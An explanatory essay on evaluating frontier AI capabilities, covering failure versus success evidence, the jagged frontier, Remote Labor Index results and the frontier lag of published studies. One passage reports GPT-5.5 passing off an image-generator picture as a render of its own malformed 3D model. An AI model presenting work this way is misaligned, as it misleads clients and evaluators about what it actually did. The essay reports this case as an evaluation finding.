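# Tracking what frontier AI systems can do as they change every few months

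## What a success or a failure shows about an AI system

Capability evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do. Companies rely on it to decide which work to give to AI, and governments rely on it to decide which dangers to prepare for. It differs from ordinary testing mainly because developers release stronger systems every few months, so a careful finding about what AI fails at can be out of date before anyone publishes it.

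Most of the interest is in frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in the spring of 2023 but is far from one at the end of 2026.

### The model and the system around it

A model is a trained network that takes in text or images and produces an output, usually text. People almost always use a model as part of a system, which also includes a scaffold (the software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and act in many steps), the tools themselves, the instructions the model receives, settings such as how long it may reason before answering, and any filters the developer has added.

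An AI product can fail a test because of its safeguards rather than the limits of its underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. Fable is available to any customer and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says that in most applications the safeguards pass flagged questions to less capable models, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A biologist who gets a poor answer from Fable 5.2 may therefore have tested Opus 5, and in that case the answer doesn't show that the newer model lacks the knowledge.

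A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. For example, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) scored each AI by the share of 240 freelance projects on which its work was at least as good as the professional's. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best through prompts, tools, settings and repeated attempts. Every benchmark score depends on both the model and the elicitation, and nobody can tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

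### Why one success outweighs many failures

If a system completes a task once, without the answer having been leaked to it, and the work stands up to inspection, then the system can do that task. A hundred later failures would change our estimate of how often it succeeds, but not the conclusion that it can. A failure shows only that this model did not do the task with this set-up and this number of attempts.

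One success is enough to show that a system can do X, but showing that it cannot would mean ruling out every prompt, tool, setting and attempt that anyone might have tried, and a tester only ever tries a few. The claim "AI cannot do X" also leaves out the date and the configuration. A complete version might be "in October 2025, GPT-5 in a command-line scaffold did not do X in one attempt", which is usually all that the evidence supports.

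Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 on 240 projects in two scaffolds. It completed four projects (1.7%) when it worked by typing commands and two (0.8%) when it operated a computer's graphical interface. Those numbers are far too small to establish that typing commands is twice as good, but GPT-5 did complete at least two projects by typing commands that it failed through the graphical interface. Whether the scaffold or luck made the difference, a tester with only the graphical run would have listed those projects among the things GPT-5 cannot do.

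If a system succeeds on one attempt in ten, the chance that it fails ten independent attempts in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Ten straight failures are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as high as 26%. These figures account only for chance within one set-up. Improving the prompt or adding a missing tool changes the success rate, and repeating the old set-up gives no information about that change.

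Someone who checks only the finished product can record a success that didn't happen. One of the freelance projects called for a floor plan, a 3D design and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, delivered an attractive picture. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that develops the index with Scale Labs, the evaluators compared the picture with the 3D model it was supposed to be based on. The 3D model was untextured and malformed, and GPT-5.5 had made the picture with an image generator.

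Even a genuine success does not show that a system is reliable. A system that gets a job right one time in forty can do the job, but it is too unreliable to depend on. Whether capability or reliability matters more depends on the purpose of the test. Someone worried about misuse wants to know whether any set-up within an attacker's reach can do the dangerous thing even occasionally, so a failed test gives little reassurance. Someone choosing office software wants to know whether a particular system does the work dependably this month. Repeated failures answer that question quite well, but they are misleading when used as evidence of what AI in general cannot do.

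### Why human difficulty is a poor guide

An AI system's capability boundary consists of the tasks it completes only some of the time, between those it nearly always completes and those it never does. We can roughly guess where a person's boundary is because human abilities tend to come in a familiar order. For example, an accountant who can handle the accounts for a merger can presumably add up a column of figures. Such guesses work poorly for AI systems.

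The common name for this unevenness, the "jagged frontier", comes from an experiment with management consultants. (Frontier here means the limit of what AI can do, not the newest models.) In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) worked with Boston Consulting Group to test 758 of its consultants, about 7% of those in non-managerial roles. The researchers split the consultants between two sets of tasks. Each consultant first did a comparable task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course in how to prompt it.

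The first set, which 385 consultants received, had 18 tasks about inventing a shoe for a neglected market, such as brainstorming ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 was useful for this. Graders marked the answers from 1 to 10. The average was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with GPT-4 and the course. Consultants with AI also finished more of the tasks and reached the last question roughly a quarter sooner.

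The other 373 consultants had to advise a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most room to grow. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes containing details that changed the right answer. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the course. (The "19%" in the paper's abstract is the average of the two drops, in percentage points.) The course seems to have lowered accuracy further, although the gap between the two AI groups is only weakly significant. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones.

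The experiment is good evidence for its central point because it was randomised and preregistered, the participants were skilled, and both sets of tasks looked to them like ordinary work of similar difficulty. It is much weaker evidence about how often professionals will meet a task that looks ordinary but that GPT-4 handles badly. Only one task was beyond the boundary, and the researchers had built it and tested it repeatedly to make sure that GPT-4 would struggle. They also measured consultants using GPT-4 rather than GPT-4 alone, so part of the drop reflects people accepting a bad answer that they could have caught.

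The age of the result also matters. Every consultant in the AI groups used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Harvard Business School, 2026) recounts that the working paper came out that September. The journal version followed in March 2026, almost three years after the model. Dell'Acqua and colleagues say that the boundary moves, and that each new model can bring within it a task the previous one failed. Someone who cites the brand exercise today as something AI gets wrong, without having tried it on a current system, is relying on a stale negative result, meaning a reported failure of a since-surpassed system that has not yet been checked on a current one. The general finding that the boundary is uneven has held up far better than the experiment's specific placement of it.

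AI systems' abilities can be uneven because the things that make tasks hard for people need not affect a model in the same way. People find tasks hard when they take years of training, more facts than one person can remember, or more hours than anyone can concentrate. The way models are trained adds to the unevenness. Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's explanation that developers can use automatic checks of answers as a training signal, so ability "spikes" in and around the fields where such checks are possible. Mathematics and programming are two such fields. It is much harder for a computer to check whether an advertisement looks professional.

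The freelance projects offer a more direct look, since for each one the professional had reported how long the work took. If human effort tracked difficulty for AI, success should fall as the hours rise. The Center for AI Safety found the relationship flat or slightly rising. Transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game, both fairly quick for a skilled person, stayed out of reach, while models finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. The best system at that point had passed only about 38 projects, so the curve is rough, but a steep fall would probably have been visible. (Within programming, longer tasks do tend to be harder for AI, which is what makes it possible to measure systems there by time horizon, the length of task they can complete.)

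Mazeika and colleagues read the evaluators' written reasons for rejecting work and traced many failures to agents that could not check what they had made, especially when checking meant looking, listening or clicking through something interactive. This partly explains why a short job that depends on hearing a wrong note can be harder for an agent than a long job that involves only text.

### How fast the boundary moves

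The Remote Labor Index is also one of the better measures of pace, because its projects have stayed the same while the systems changed. Mazeika and colleagues hired 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work, then added some projects from elsewhere. After filtering, they kept 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project had taken its human author 11.5 hours and cost $200. The largest took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work.

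An AI agent receives the brief and files for a project and has to produce the whole deliverable. Three people independently compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the share of projects that a majority of the three accept. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but dropped them because work could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

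The reported 94.4% agreement between evaluators is limited evidence that the early scores are reliable, because nearly all the work failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of the work would also agree about 94% of the time. A better reason to trust the scores is that many of the failures were obvious. Nearly 18% of the deliverables contained corrupted files and about 36% were incomplete, including a video that ran for eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes.

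| Date | Best published system | Automation rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

That is a rise from 6 to about 99 of 240 projects in thirteen months. The rise was uneven. The next-best systems in Anthropic's November table, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 21.3% and 20.8%, so a single release roughly doubled the best score. The table reports the 41.3% result at "high effort" but otherwise uses each model's highest setting, so the model may be able to do somewhat better.

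The July figure was reported as 16.1% and later as 15.8%. Clark (2026) gave the first figure in *Import AI 464*, a newsletter on AI research. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, explains that US export controls had interrupted the run after 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%. The later figure matches 38 passes out of 240, so it presumably covers all the projects.

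It is harder to establish how much of the rise came from the models, because the set-up improved as well. For the July round, the Center for AI Safety moved the models into the commercial coding agents that developers use and gave them a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. Each project could run for up to 24 hours on a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose usage costs more. The evaluators also added a second AI agent to criticise the work and send it back for revision, which they found improved the results. The old and new scores therefore reflect changes in both the models and the set-up, and no one can divide the gain cleanly between them. That matters a great deal for judging how much better the models have become, but it may not matter much for judging what AI can do, since the AI did complete the projects that passed in July, whatever made that possible.

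Pass/fail scoring does not show improvement in work that still fails. Almost all the AI deliverables in the October 2025 study failed, but when evaluators compared pairs of them and chose the one closer to acceptable, newer models generally beat older ones. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring still counted as unprofessional because the setting for the stone was crude, but it was much better than what earlier systems had produced. Many failures of this kind can turn into passes within a release or two.

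The 41.3% success rate applies only to the projects tested, more than half of which still fail, and not to remote work as a whole. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve dealing with the client or working in a team. They also left out others that were awkward to evaluate, including back-end programming, where current systems might well have done better than average.

The original finding was accurate in October 2025 but misled people a year later. Mazeika and colleagues wrote at the time that most such work "currently remains far beyond" AI agents. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reported this as "today's AI agents fail at 97% of real remote work tasks", which was also fair when it appeared, but a reader who finds the article now will take "today" to mean the present. Even Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, a reference page from a research group that tracks AI progress,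 still describes current scores as in the low single digits.

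## Finding out how old the evidence is

Claims about what AI can or cannot do rest on tests run some time ago. To work out how long ago, a reader needs to know which version of the model the researchers tested, when they ran the test, and when the result first appeared. The reader can then look up the best model available on each of those dates, and the best one now. The gap between the tested model and the best available one is called the frontier lag, and it keeps growing after publication. A reader who went only by the journal's date would mistake the consultants' experiment with GPT-4 for a recent result.

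### Working out the dates

Product names are often too vague to identify a model. OpenAI has changed the model behind ChatGPT many times since 2022, and has often given paying users a stronger one. A full identifier is much more precise, such as "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07_medium" in Epoch AI's data. It refers to the version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model than GPT-5, that OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, set to a medium amount of reasoning. Because the date is the model's release date, the test took place on that day or later.

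If a paper gives the date of the test, it is usually in the methods section or an appendix. If it doesn't, the test normally took place between the model's release and the day the authors submitted the paper or first posted it online. Occasionally a test is later than that, because authors add a newer model while revising. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) found 11 journal articles out of 556 in which the newest model came out after the journal had received the manuscript, though some of these may be errors in the recorded dates. The publication date to use is that of the earliest public version, which is often a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review).

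A reader can compare the tested model with others using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure of general capability. The difference between two ECI scores is informative, but a score means little by itself.

Suppose a journal article published online on 1 December 2025 concludes that AI cannot reliably reconcile patients' medication lists. The methods section lists the model as OpenAI's o1 and the test date as 15 May 2025. Epoch AI's table of leading models gives o1's release date as 17 December 2024 and its score as 142.7.

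| Date | Event | Best model on the index | Points by which o1 trails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2024 | OpenAI releases o1 | o1 (142.7) | 0 |
| 15 May 2025 | The authors run the test | OpenAI's o3 (147.1) | 4.4 |
| 1 December 2025 | The article appears | Google's Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) | 11.3 |
| December 2026 | Someone cites the article | About 168, by extrapolation | About 25 |

The last row assumes that the best score kept rising by 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI measured after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. For actual use, a reader would look up the current score instead. Epoch AI recalculates scores as it adds results, so the gap between two models whose scores come from different tables, such as o1 and Gemini 3 Pro here, is approximate.

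The model tested, o1, was 149 days old at the time of the test and 349 days old when the article appeared. A newer model, o3, had been out for a month by the time of the test and could have been used instead. The article shows that o1 did not do the job reliably in May 2025 with the set-up used. It contains no evidence about o3 or anything released since.

If the paper had left out the test date, a reader would have to assume one, and the estimate of how far behind o1 was when tested would depend on that date. The gap would be 11.3 points if the test took place on the day of publication, and 4.4 points if it took place 180 days earlier, on 4 June 2025. o1 was released less than a year before publication, and the gap was zero on its release day, the earliest possible test date.

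Even the year of a test may not be precise enough. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, a record according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). By the dates in Epoch AI's table, o1 led for 104 days, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which replaced it, led for 16.

### How far behind the published research is

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) attempts this comparison for the academic literature as a whole. It studies the "publication elicitation gap", the difference between the AI systems a paper tested and the systems a reasonable reader today would take it to be about. The gap can arise because the tested model was old, because it was a cheaper version of a stronger model already on sale, or because the paper did not describe the model's settings. *Frontier Lag* gives the hypothetical example of a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with no tools or reasoning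 mode, and whose abstract concludes that large language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract cannot tell how narrow the test was. *Frontier Lag* estimates that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general.

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026, and used an AI model to sort the 112,303 results. Of these, 18,574 were admissible, meaning that they reported a numerical result from testing a named language model on an applied task, such as answering medical or legal questions. For 12,668 papers, the researchers could compare the tested model's ECI score with the best score at the time of the test. If a paper covered several models, they used the strongest.

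The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points. About 17% of the papers had tested the best model then available. The gap grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication. The best score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the models in papers improved roughly two-thirds as fast as the best ones.

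The 10.45 figure depends heavily on guessed test dates. Gringras and Salahshoor could search the full text of 4,757 papers for the date of the test, and found it in only 877 (18.4%). For all the others, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the day the model was released if that was later. Among the 746 papers with both a stated date and a usable score, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of 10.45.

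Part of the difference may be that papers that state the date are not typical. They are more common in medicine, where 28% of papers state it, than in coding, where 5% do, and researchers careful enough to record the date may also be more careful to pick a recent model. But the assumed delay of 180 days could account for much of the difference. When Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 365 days instead, the median for the whole set fell to 3.83, close to the figure for the dated papers.

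The 180-day figure may be too low for journal articles. Journals take roughly that long to publish a paper after submission, so the figure assumes that researchers test a model on the day they submit. Most presumably need weeks or months after the test to analyse the results and write them up, and the best model would have been weaker at that earlier date. For preprints, which researchers post soon after finishing them, 180 days may be too long. On balance, 10.45 is probably too high as an estimate of how far the typical model was behind the best one when researchers tested it. The conclusion that it was behind is much safer, since the median stayed above zero under every assumption tried.

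The gap on the day of publication is arguably more useful to someone reading a paper, and it hardly depends on the assumed delay. Setting that delay to zero approximates this gap and gives a median of 14.84 points.

The growth figure is less stable than its narrow confidence interval (3.75 to 4.45) suggests. Assuming a delay of 365 days lowers it from 4.07 points a year to 1.83. The gap also didn't grow steadily. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 in 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. Nearly all the 2023 papers tested either GPT-4, which gave a gap of zero, or the older GPT-3.5, which gave a gap of 12.63.

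### Measuring the same delay in days and quarters

Because test dates were missing, Gabashvili measured only to publication. The sample was 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that compared language models with one another, with people or with a fixed standard. For each one, Gabashvili counted the days from the release of the newest identifiable model in the paper to the day the paper first appeared online. The median was 474 days, or nearly 16 months.

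| Year of publication | Publications | Median age of newest model (days) | 90th percentile (days) | Successor already released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 190 | 246 | 365 | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 497 | 482 | 654 | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 426 | 557 | 996 | 91.9% |
| 2026, to 28 November | 732 | 531 | 1,295 | 97.0% |

A successor here is a later model from the same developer or product line, even if it is no better at the task in the paper. Some of the rise after 2023 was unavoidable, since a model released in late 2022 could not be very old in a paper from 2023. The way papers were found also changed, with nearly all those from 2023 and 2024 coming from existing literature reviews and nearly all those from 2026 coming from new searches. Still, the overall level seems about right, because the health-related papers in the sample had a median of 14.2 months, the same as Kim, Landman and Sundaram found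 in a separate analysis of 5,343 medical papers.

The average age of the models in published studies rises by a day every day unless researchers move to newer ones, so it is easy to read too much into a rise. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) asked whether researchers were moving to newer models fast enough to keep the gap between release and publication constant. They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research, covering January 2023 to June 2026. In 5,775 of them, they could identify a model and compute the lag, in quarters of a year, from the release of the newest model named to publication. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

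They then calculated how the lag would have grown if researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, where a family is a line such as GPT-4 with all its updates. It would have grown by 0.753 quarters every quarter, reaching 10.92 quarters by mid-2026. The growth would have been less than a full quarter each time because some of those families were still getting updates. The lag actually grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter, about 44% of that rate, so the move to newer models prevented about 56% of the growth.

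The averages seem to conflict for 2026, when the medical lag was still rising but Gabashvili's median had dipped. The two studies use different samples and different statistics. Bin Tareaf and colleagues report a mean, which very old models pull upwards, and the 90th percentile in Gabashvili's data kept rising steeply. The typical paper may therefore have stopped getting more dated while the most dated papers became even more dated.

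Days, quarters and index points each miss something. Days and quarters treat every newly released model as current, however weak it is. GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning scores 141.96 on the ECI, 8 points below GPT-5, which OpenAI released alongside it, and slightly below o1, which was then almost eight months old. A paper that tested GPT-5 mini in its first week would have a lag of a few days and a gap of 8 points. Index points capture this difference, but calculating them requires a date for the test and a score for the model, and nearly a third of Gringras and Salahshoor's admissible papers covered no model with a score. A general index can also be misleading for a model that specialises in one field. Quarters are the coarsest unit, so a model released on 31 March and a paper published on 1 April count as one quarter apart.

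Identifying the model is a weak point of all three studies. Bin Tareaf and colleagues had software search titles and abstracts for names, so they missed any model mentioned only in the methods section. They could compute a lag for 87% of comparative evaluations but only 36% of preprints. Some model names also have other meanings in medicine, such as the acronym of a clinical trial. Their check flagged about 12% of Gemini matches as doubtful, though only 2% of all records were affected. Gringras and Salahshoor also worked mostly from abstracts. When two people independently picked the main model in a sample of 177 papers, they agreed on 72%, below the standard the researchers had set in advance.

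The unversioned name "ChatGPT" causes more trouble than any of these. Gringras and Salahshoor counted it as GPT-3.5 Turbo by default. When they instead assumed the best OpenAI model available in ChatGPT at the time, the median gap fell from 10.45 to 2.21. That assumption is too generous, but the default is too harsh. In 189 cases where the full text identified the model, it was stronger than GPT-3.5 Turbo in 119 and never weaker. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also group ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, and the 2,070 records in that group had a median lag of eight quarters, so some of the measured medical lag probably comes from careless naming. Gabashvili left out papers with unidentifiable versions, which avoids the error but also removes some of the worst-reported work.

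### Why researchers test old models

Most of the delay comes before peer review. For 545 journal articles, Gabashvili could measure both the model's age when the journal received the manuscript and the time from then until publication. The medians were 299 days and 137 days. Of the articles published after a successor to the model was released, 80.6% had also reached the journal after that release, so even instant publication would have come after it.

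Those 299 days may include the model's age when the research began, months spent on ethics approval and data collection, or delays from the paper being rejected elsewhere. Gabashvili had no start dates for the research, so could not separate these. The time before submission did not clearly differ between evaluations with human graders and automated ones, but this is weak evidence because Gabashvili could classify the graders in only 40% of cases. The models in preprints were about 109 days newer than those in manuscripts arriving at journals. This suggests that preprint authors work faster or choose newer models, although the difference was no longer significant in an analysis that adjusted for more factors.

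Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that the age of the evidence depends more on which model researchers choose than on how long the research takes. They support this with data on randomised trials, the most rigorous design in medicine. The median trial tested a model released seven quarters before publication, compared with one quarter for the median preprint. But among studies of model families still being updated, trials were no further behind than other designs. The gap arose because 62% of trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints.

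Choice of model is probably part of the explanation, but the data can't show how large a part. A trial that began in 2023 with GPT-3.5, then a common choice, and finished in 2025 would count as having chosen a discontinued family, even though its model was out of date because the trial took two years. The comparison among current families includes only 22 trials. Half the trials did not specify a version in the title or abstract, so some trials counted as tests of GPT-3.5 may have used whatever newer model ChatGPT was running.

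Cost and access are plausible causes, but none of these studies measured them. The strongest models usually cost more per answer, so a test with thousands of questions may cost more than a research grant covers. Free accounts often come with a weaker model. Gringras and Salahshoor found that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026, which fits this explanation but could also reflect slow publication or habit. A February 2026 news report, Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, cites a study of AI therapy that used GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku. Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model in its generation, so its age was only part of the problem.

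Testing an old model can also be the right decision. Researchers may want to repeat an earlier experiment exactly, or keep one version throughout a long study so that the results are comparable. Gabashvili therefore warns against judging papers by how new their models are, and points out that a stated test date would let readers tell whether the researchers chose an old model deliberately or the paper was slow to be published.

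A delay of the same length now matters more than it used to, because researchers move on from each model sooner. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them, counting only papers that had used the model. Use of a model typically rises, peaks and declines. For each later year of release, use peaked 27% sooner and stayed above half its peak for 23% less time. Models from 2019 peaked after about four years and those from 2023 after about eighteen months. The data end in 2025, so they would miss a late peak for a 2023 model, and the true shortening may be smaller. But if use peaks at eighteen months, Gabashvili's median delay of nearly sixteen months would take up most of the period in which other researchers are still adopting the model.

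## Judging whether a reported failure still holds

An old result needs checking, but it may still be true. Some failures that researchers reported in 2023 are mostly gone, while others are easy to reproduce today. To guess whether a failure still holds, a reader has to know why the system failed.

### Sorting failures by cause

Most reported failures have at least one of four causes.

| Cause | Typical sign | What could remove the failure |
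|---|---|---|
| Limits of one model generation | Newer models score much higher on the same test | A newer model |
| Limits of the test set-up | The same model succeeds when the tester changes the format, tools or output allowance | A fairer test |
| Limits in how people use the system | The model does well alone and badly with users | Practice, a better interface, or a model that asks better questions |
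| Limits that follow from how models work | Every model built in the same way fails, and there is an explanation of why it should | A different training method, or a way round the problem |

A course at the University of Cape Town instead sorts failures into three classes: patched, reduced but persistent, and structural. The first two describe what has happened so far, so anyone can check them by re-running the test. "Structural" is a prediction that the failure will remain for as long as developers build models in the same way. A low score can't establish that without an explanation of why the failure occurs and evidence that newer models still show it.

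### The reversal curse

In 2023 the reversal curse looked like a strong candidate for the structural class. A model that learns "A is B" in training may fail to answer a question that starts from B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) by giving existing models extra training on short statements about invented people, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. They used sets of 30 facts, each worded 30 ways.

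Given a description, the largest GPT-3 model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time if the description had come before the name in training, and never if the name had come first. In the second case, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, more data and more paraphrases made no difference.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 1,000 real celebrities. Given a celebrity's name, it could name the parents 79% of the time. Given one of those parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. They called this part of the study tentative because they did not know what GPT-4's training data contained and because OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold personal information.

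The paper therefore supports two claims that people often treat as one. The narrow claim, that a model trained only on "A is B" doesn't learn "B is A", has held up well. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of it under simplifying assumptions, showing that a model trained only on forward facts is no more likely to pick the right answer than any other when the question is reversed.

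Whether a model shows the reversal curse depends on how developers train it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports large improvements from training on each text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact. These remedies may still leave the model storing each fact as two separate entries, one for each direction. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found signs of this in models trained with related methods.

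The broad claim that chatbots can't answer reversed questions has held up much less well. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It first checked whether a model had stored a fact by asking for it in its original context, then asked about it in both directions. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. With reasoning on, the gap shrank from nine points to two. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, which suggests that the models had stored the connection but failed to retrieve it.

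The 74% is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 33%. Calderon and colleagues counted only stored facts, and text that starts from a celebrity's mother is probably rarer than text that starts from the subject of a typical Wikipedia fact. But a nine-point gap that nearly closes with reasoning is a far smaller problem than the original example suggested. Berglund and colleagues also found that a model can easily reverse a fact in its prompt, so a system that looks the fact up should avoid the problem altogether. The curse is a structural result of ordinary training, but the failure users meet is "reduced but persistent".

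### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made steadily larger. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to list every move without using tools, and the researchers collected 25 answers for each puzzle size.

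Accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, which was around eight disks (255 moves) for the Tower of Hanoi. In River Crossing, where pairs of actors and agents share a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom, most models failed with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models reasoned less, although they were well under their reasoning limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

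Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, went further. He wrote in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching general intelligence seemed "truly remote". But he conceded that many people make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks.

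*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the test set-up. One of its objections was plainly right, because a boat that holds three can't get six or more pairs across under the rules. The models had scored zero on puzzles that have no solution. The revised Apple paper leaves those sizes out. The objection doesn't explain the models' failure on the three-pair puzzle, which has a solution.

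Lawsen also argued that the models were running out of room, or stopping early because they expected to. At about 10 tokens (fragments of text) per move, an allowance of 64,000 tokens is enough to list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. This is a good reason to ignore failures on puzzles with more than 12 disks, which Shojaee and colleagues removed. The token limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the whole list takes about 2,550 tokens. The models typically made their first wrong move on those puzzles at around move 40, and a model that was saving space would stop or abbreviate the list rather than make an illegal move.

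Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, though there were too few trials for reliable statistics. The models could evidently produce the correct procedure. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test reasoning without outside help, much as a teacher may set integrals to be done by hand although software can do them. Both tests are reasonable, but a correct program shows only that an AI system can solve the puzzle, not that a model can carry out hundreds of steps in text without a mistake.

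Later tests separated the causes further. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 and again found a collapse at roughly seven or eight disks. This makes the original measurement more credible but provides little evidence about newer models. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, which removes the pressure on output length. The model still struggled from about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

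Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved River Crossing puzzles with up to 100 pairs, but these were easier than their size suggests because the boat held four, so one pair could ferry the others across in turn. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, which weakens both the Apple paper's comparisons between puzzles and the 100-pair result as a rebuttal.

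*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) is the most informative re-test. It used Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides. In the Apple study, models' accuracy was already collapsing with four checkers of each colour (24 moves). Pushkin and Abbé gave the model the strategy, allowed no tools, and asked for one move at a time. When repeated answers disagreed, their scaffold had the model look eight moves ahead and vote. GPT-5.2, on its low reasoning setting, solved the puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour (323 moves) in 80% of runs.

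Most of the remaining errors occurred at a few steps, which differed between models. At its hardest steps, GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra checker to a long row of identical ones, while o4-mini tended to leave one out. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help. Miscounting the identical letters that represent checkers is a much narrower weakness than an inability to reason.

The strategy and the scaffold contributed to the improvement along with the model, and it took a lot of computation. Pushkin and Abbé estimate about 43 million tokens for each attempt at the largest puzzle. Their result does rule out a fixed ceiling at the puzzle size where the 2025 models failed. The original failure came partly from a faulty test, partly from the limits of one generation of models, and partly from a tendency for small errors to accumulate over long exact work, which may persist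 longer than the other two causes.

### Health advice from chatbots

In an Oxford University study, members of the public acted out medical scenarios and tried to work out what was wrong, with help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Ehud Reiter, a language-technology researcher, summarises the results in his blog post *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*. At least one relevant condition was identified by 42–54% of people using GPT-4o, 39–50% using Llama 3 and 34–40% using Command R+, compared with 55–67% of a control group who could use ordinary means such as a Google search.

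The models did much better when the researchers gave them the scenario directly. They had enough medical knowledge, but much of it was lost in the exchange with the user, who might leave out an important symptom. Reiter points out that doctors know this problem well, and that getting accurate information from patients is often the hardest part of a diagnosis.

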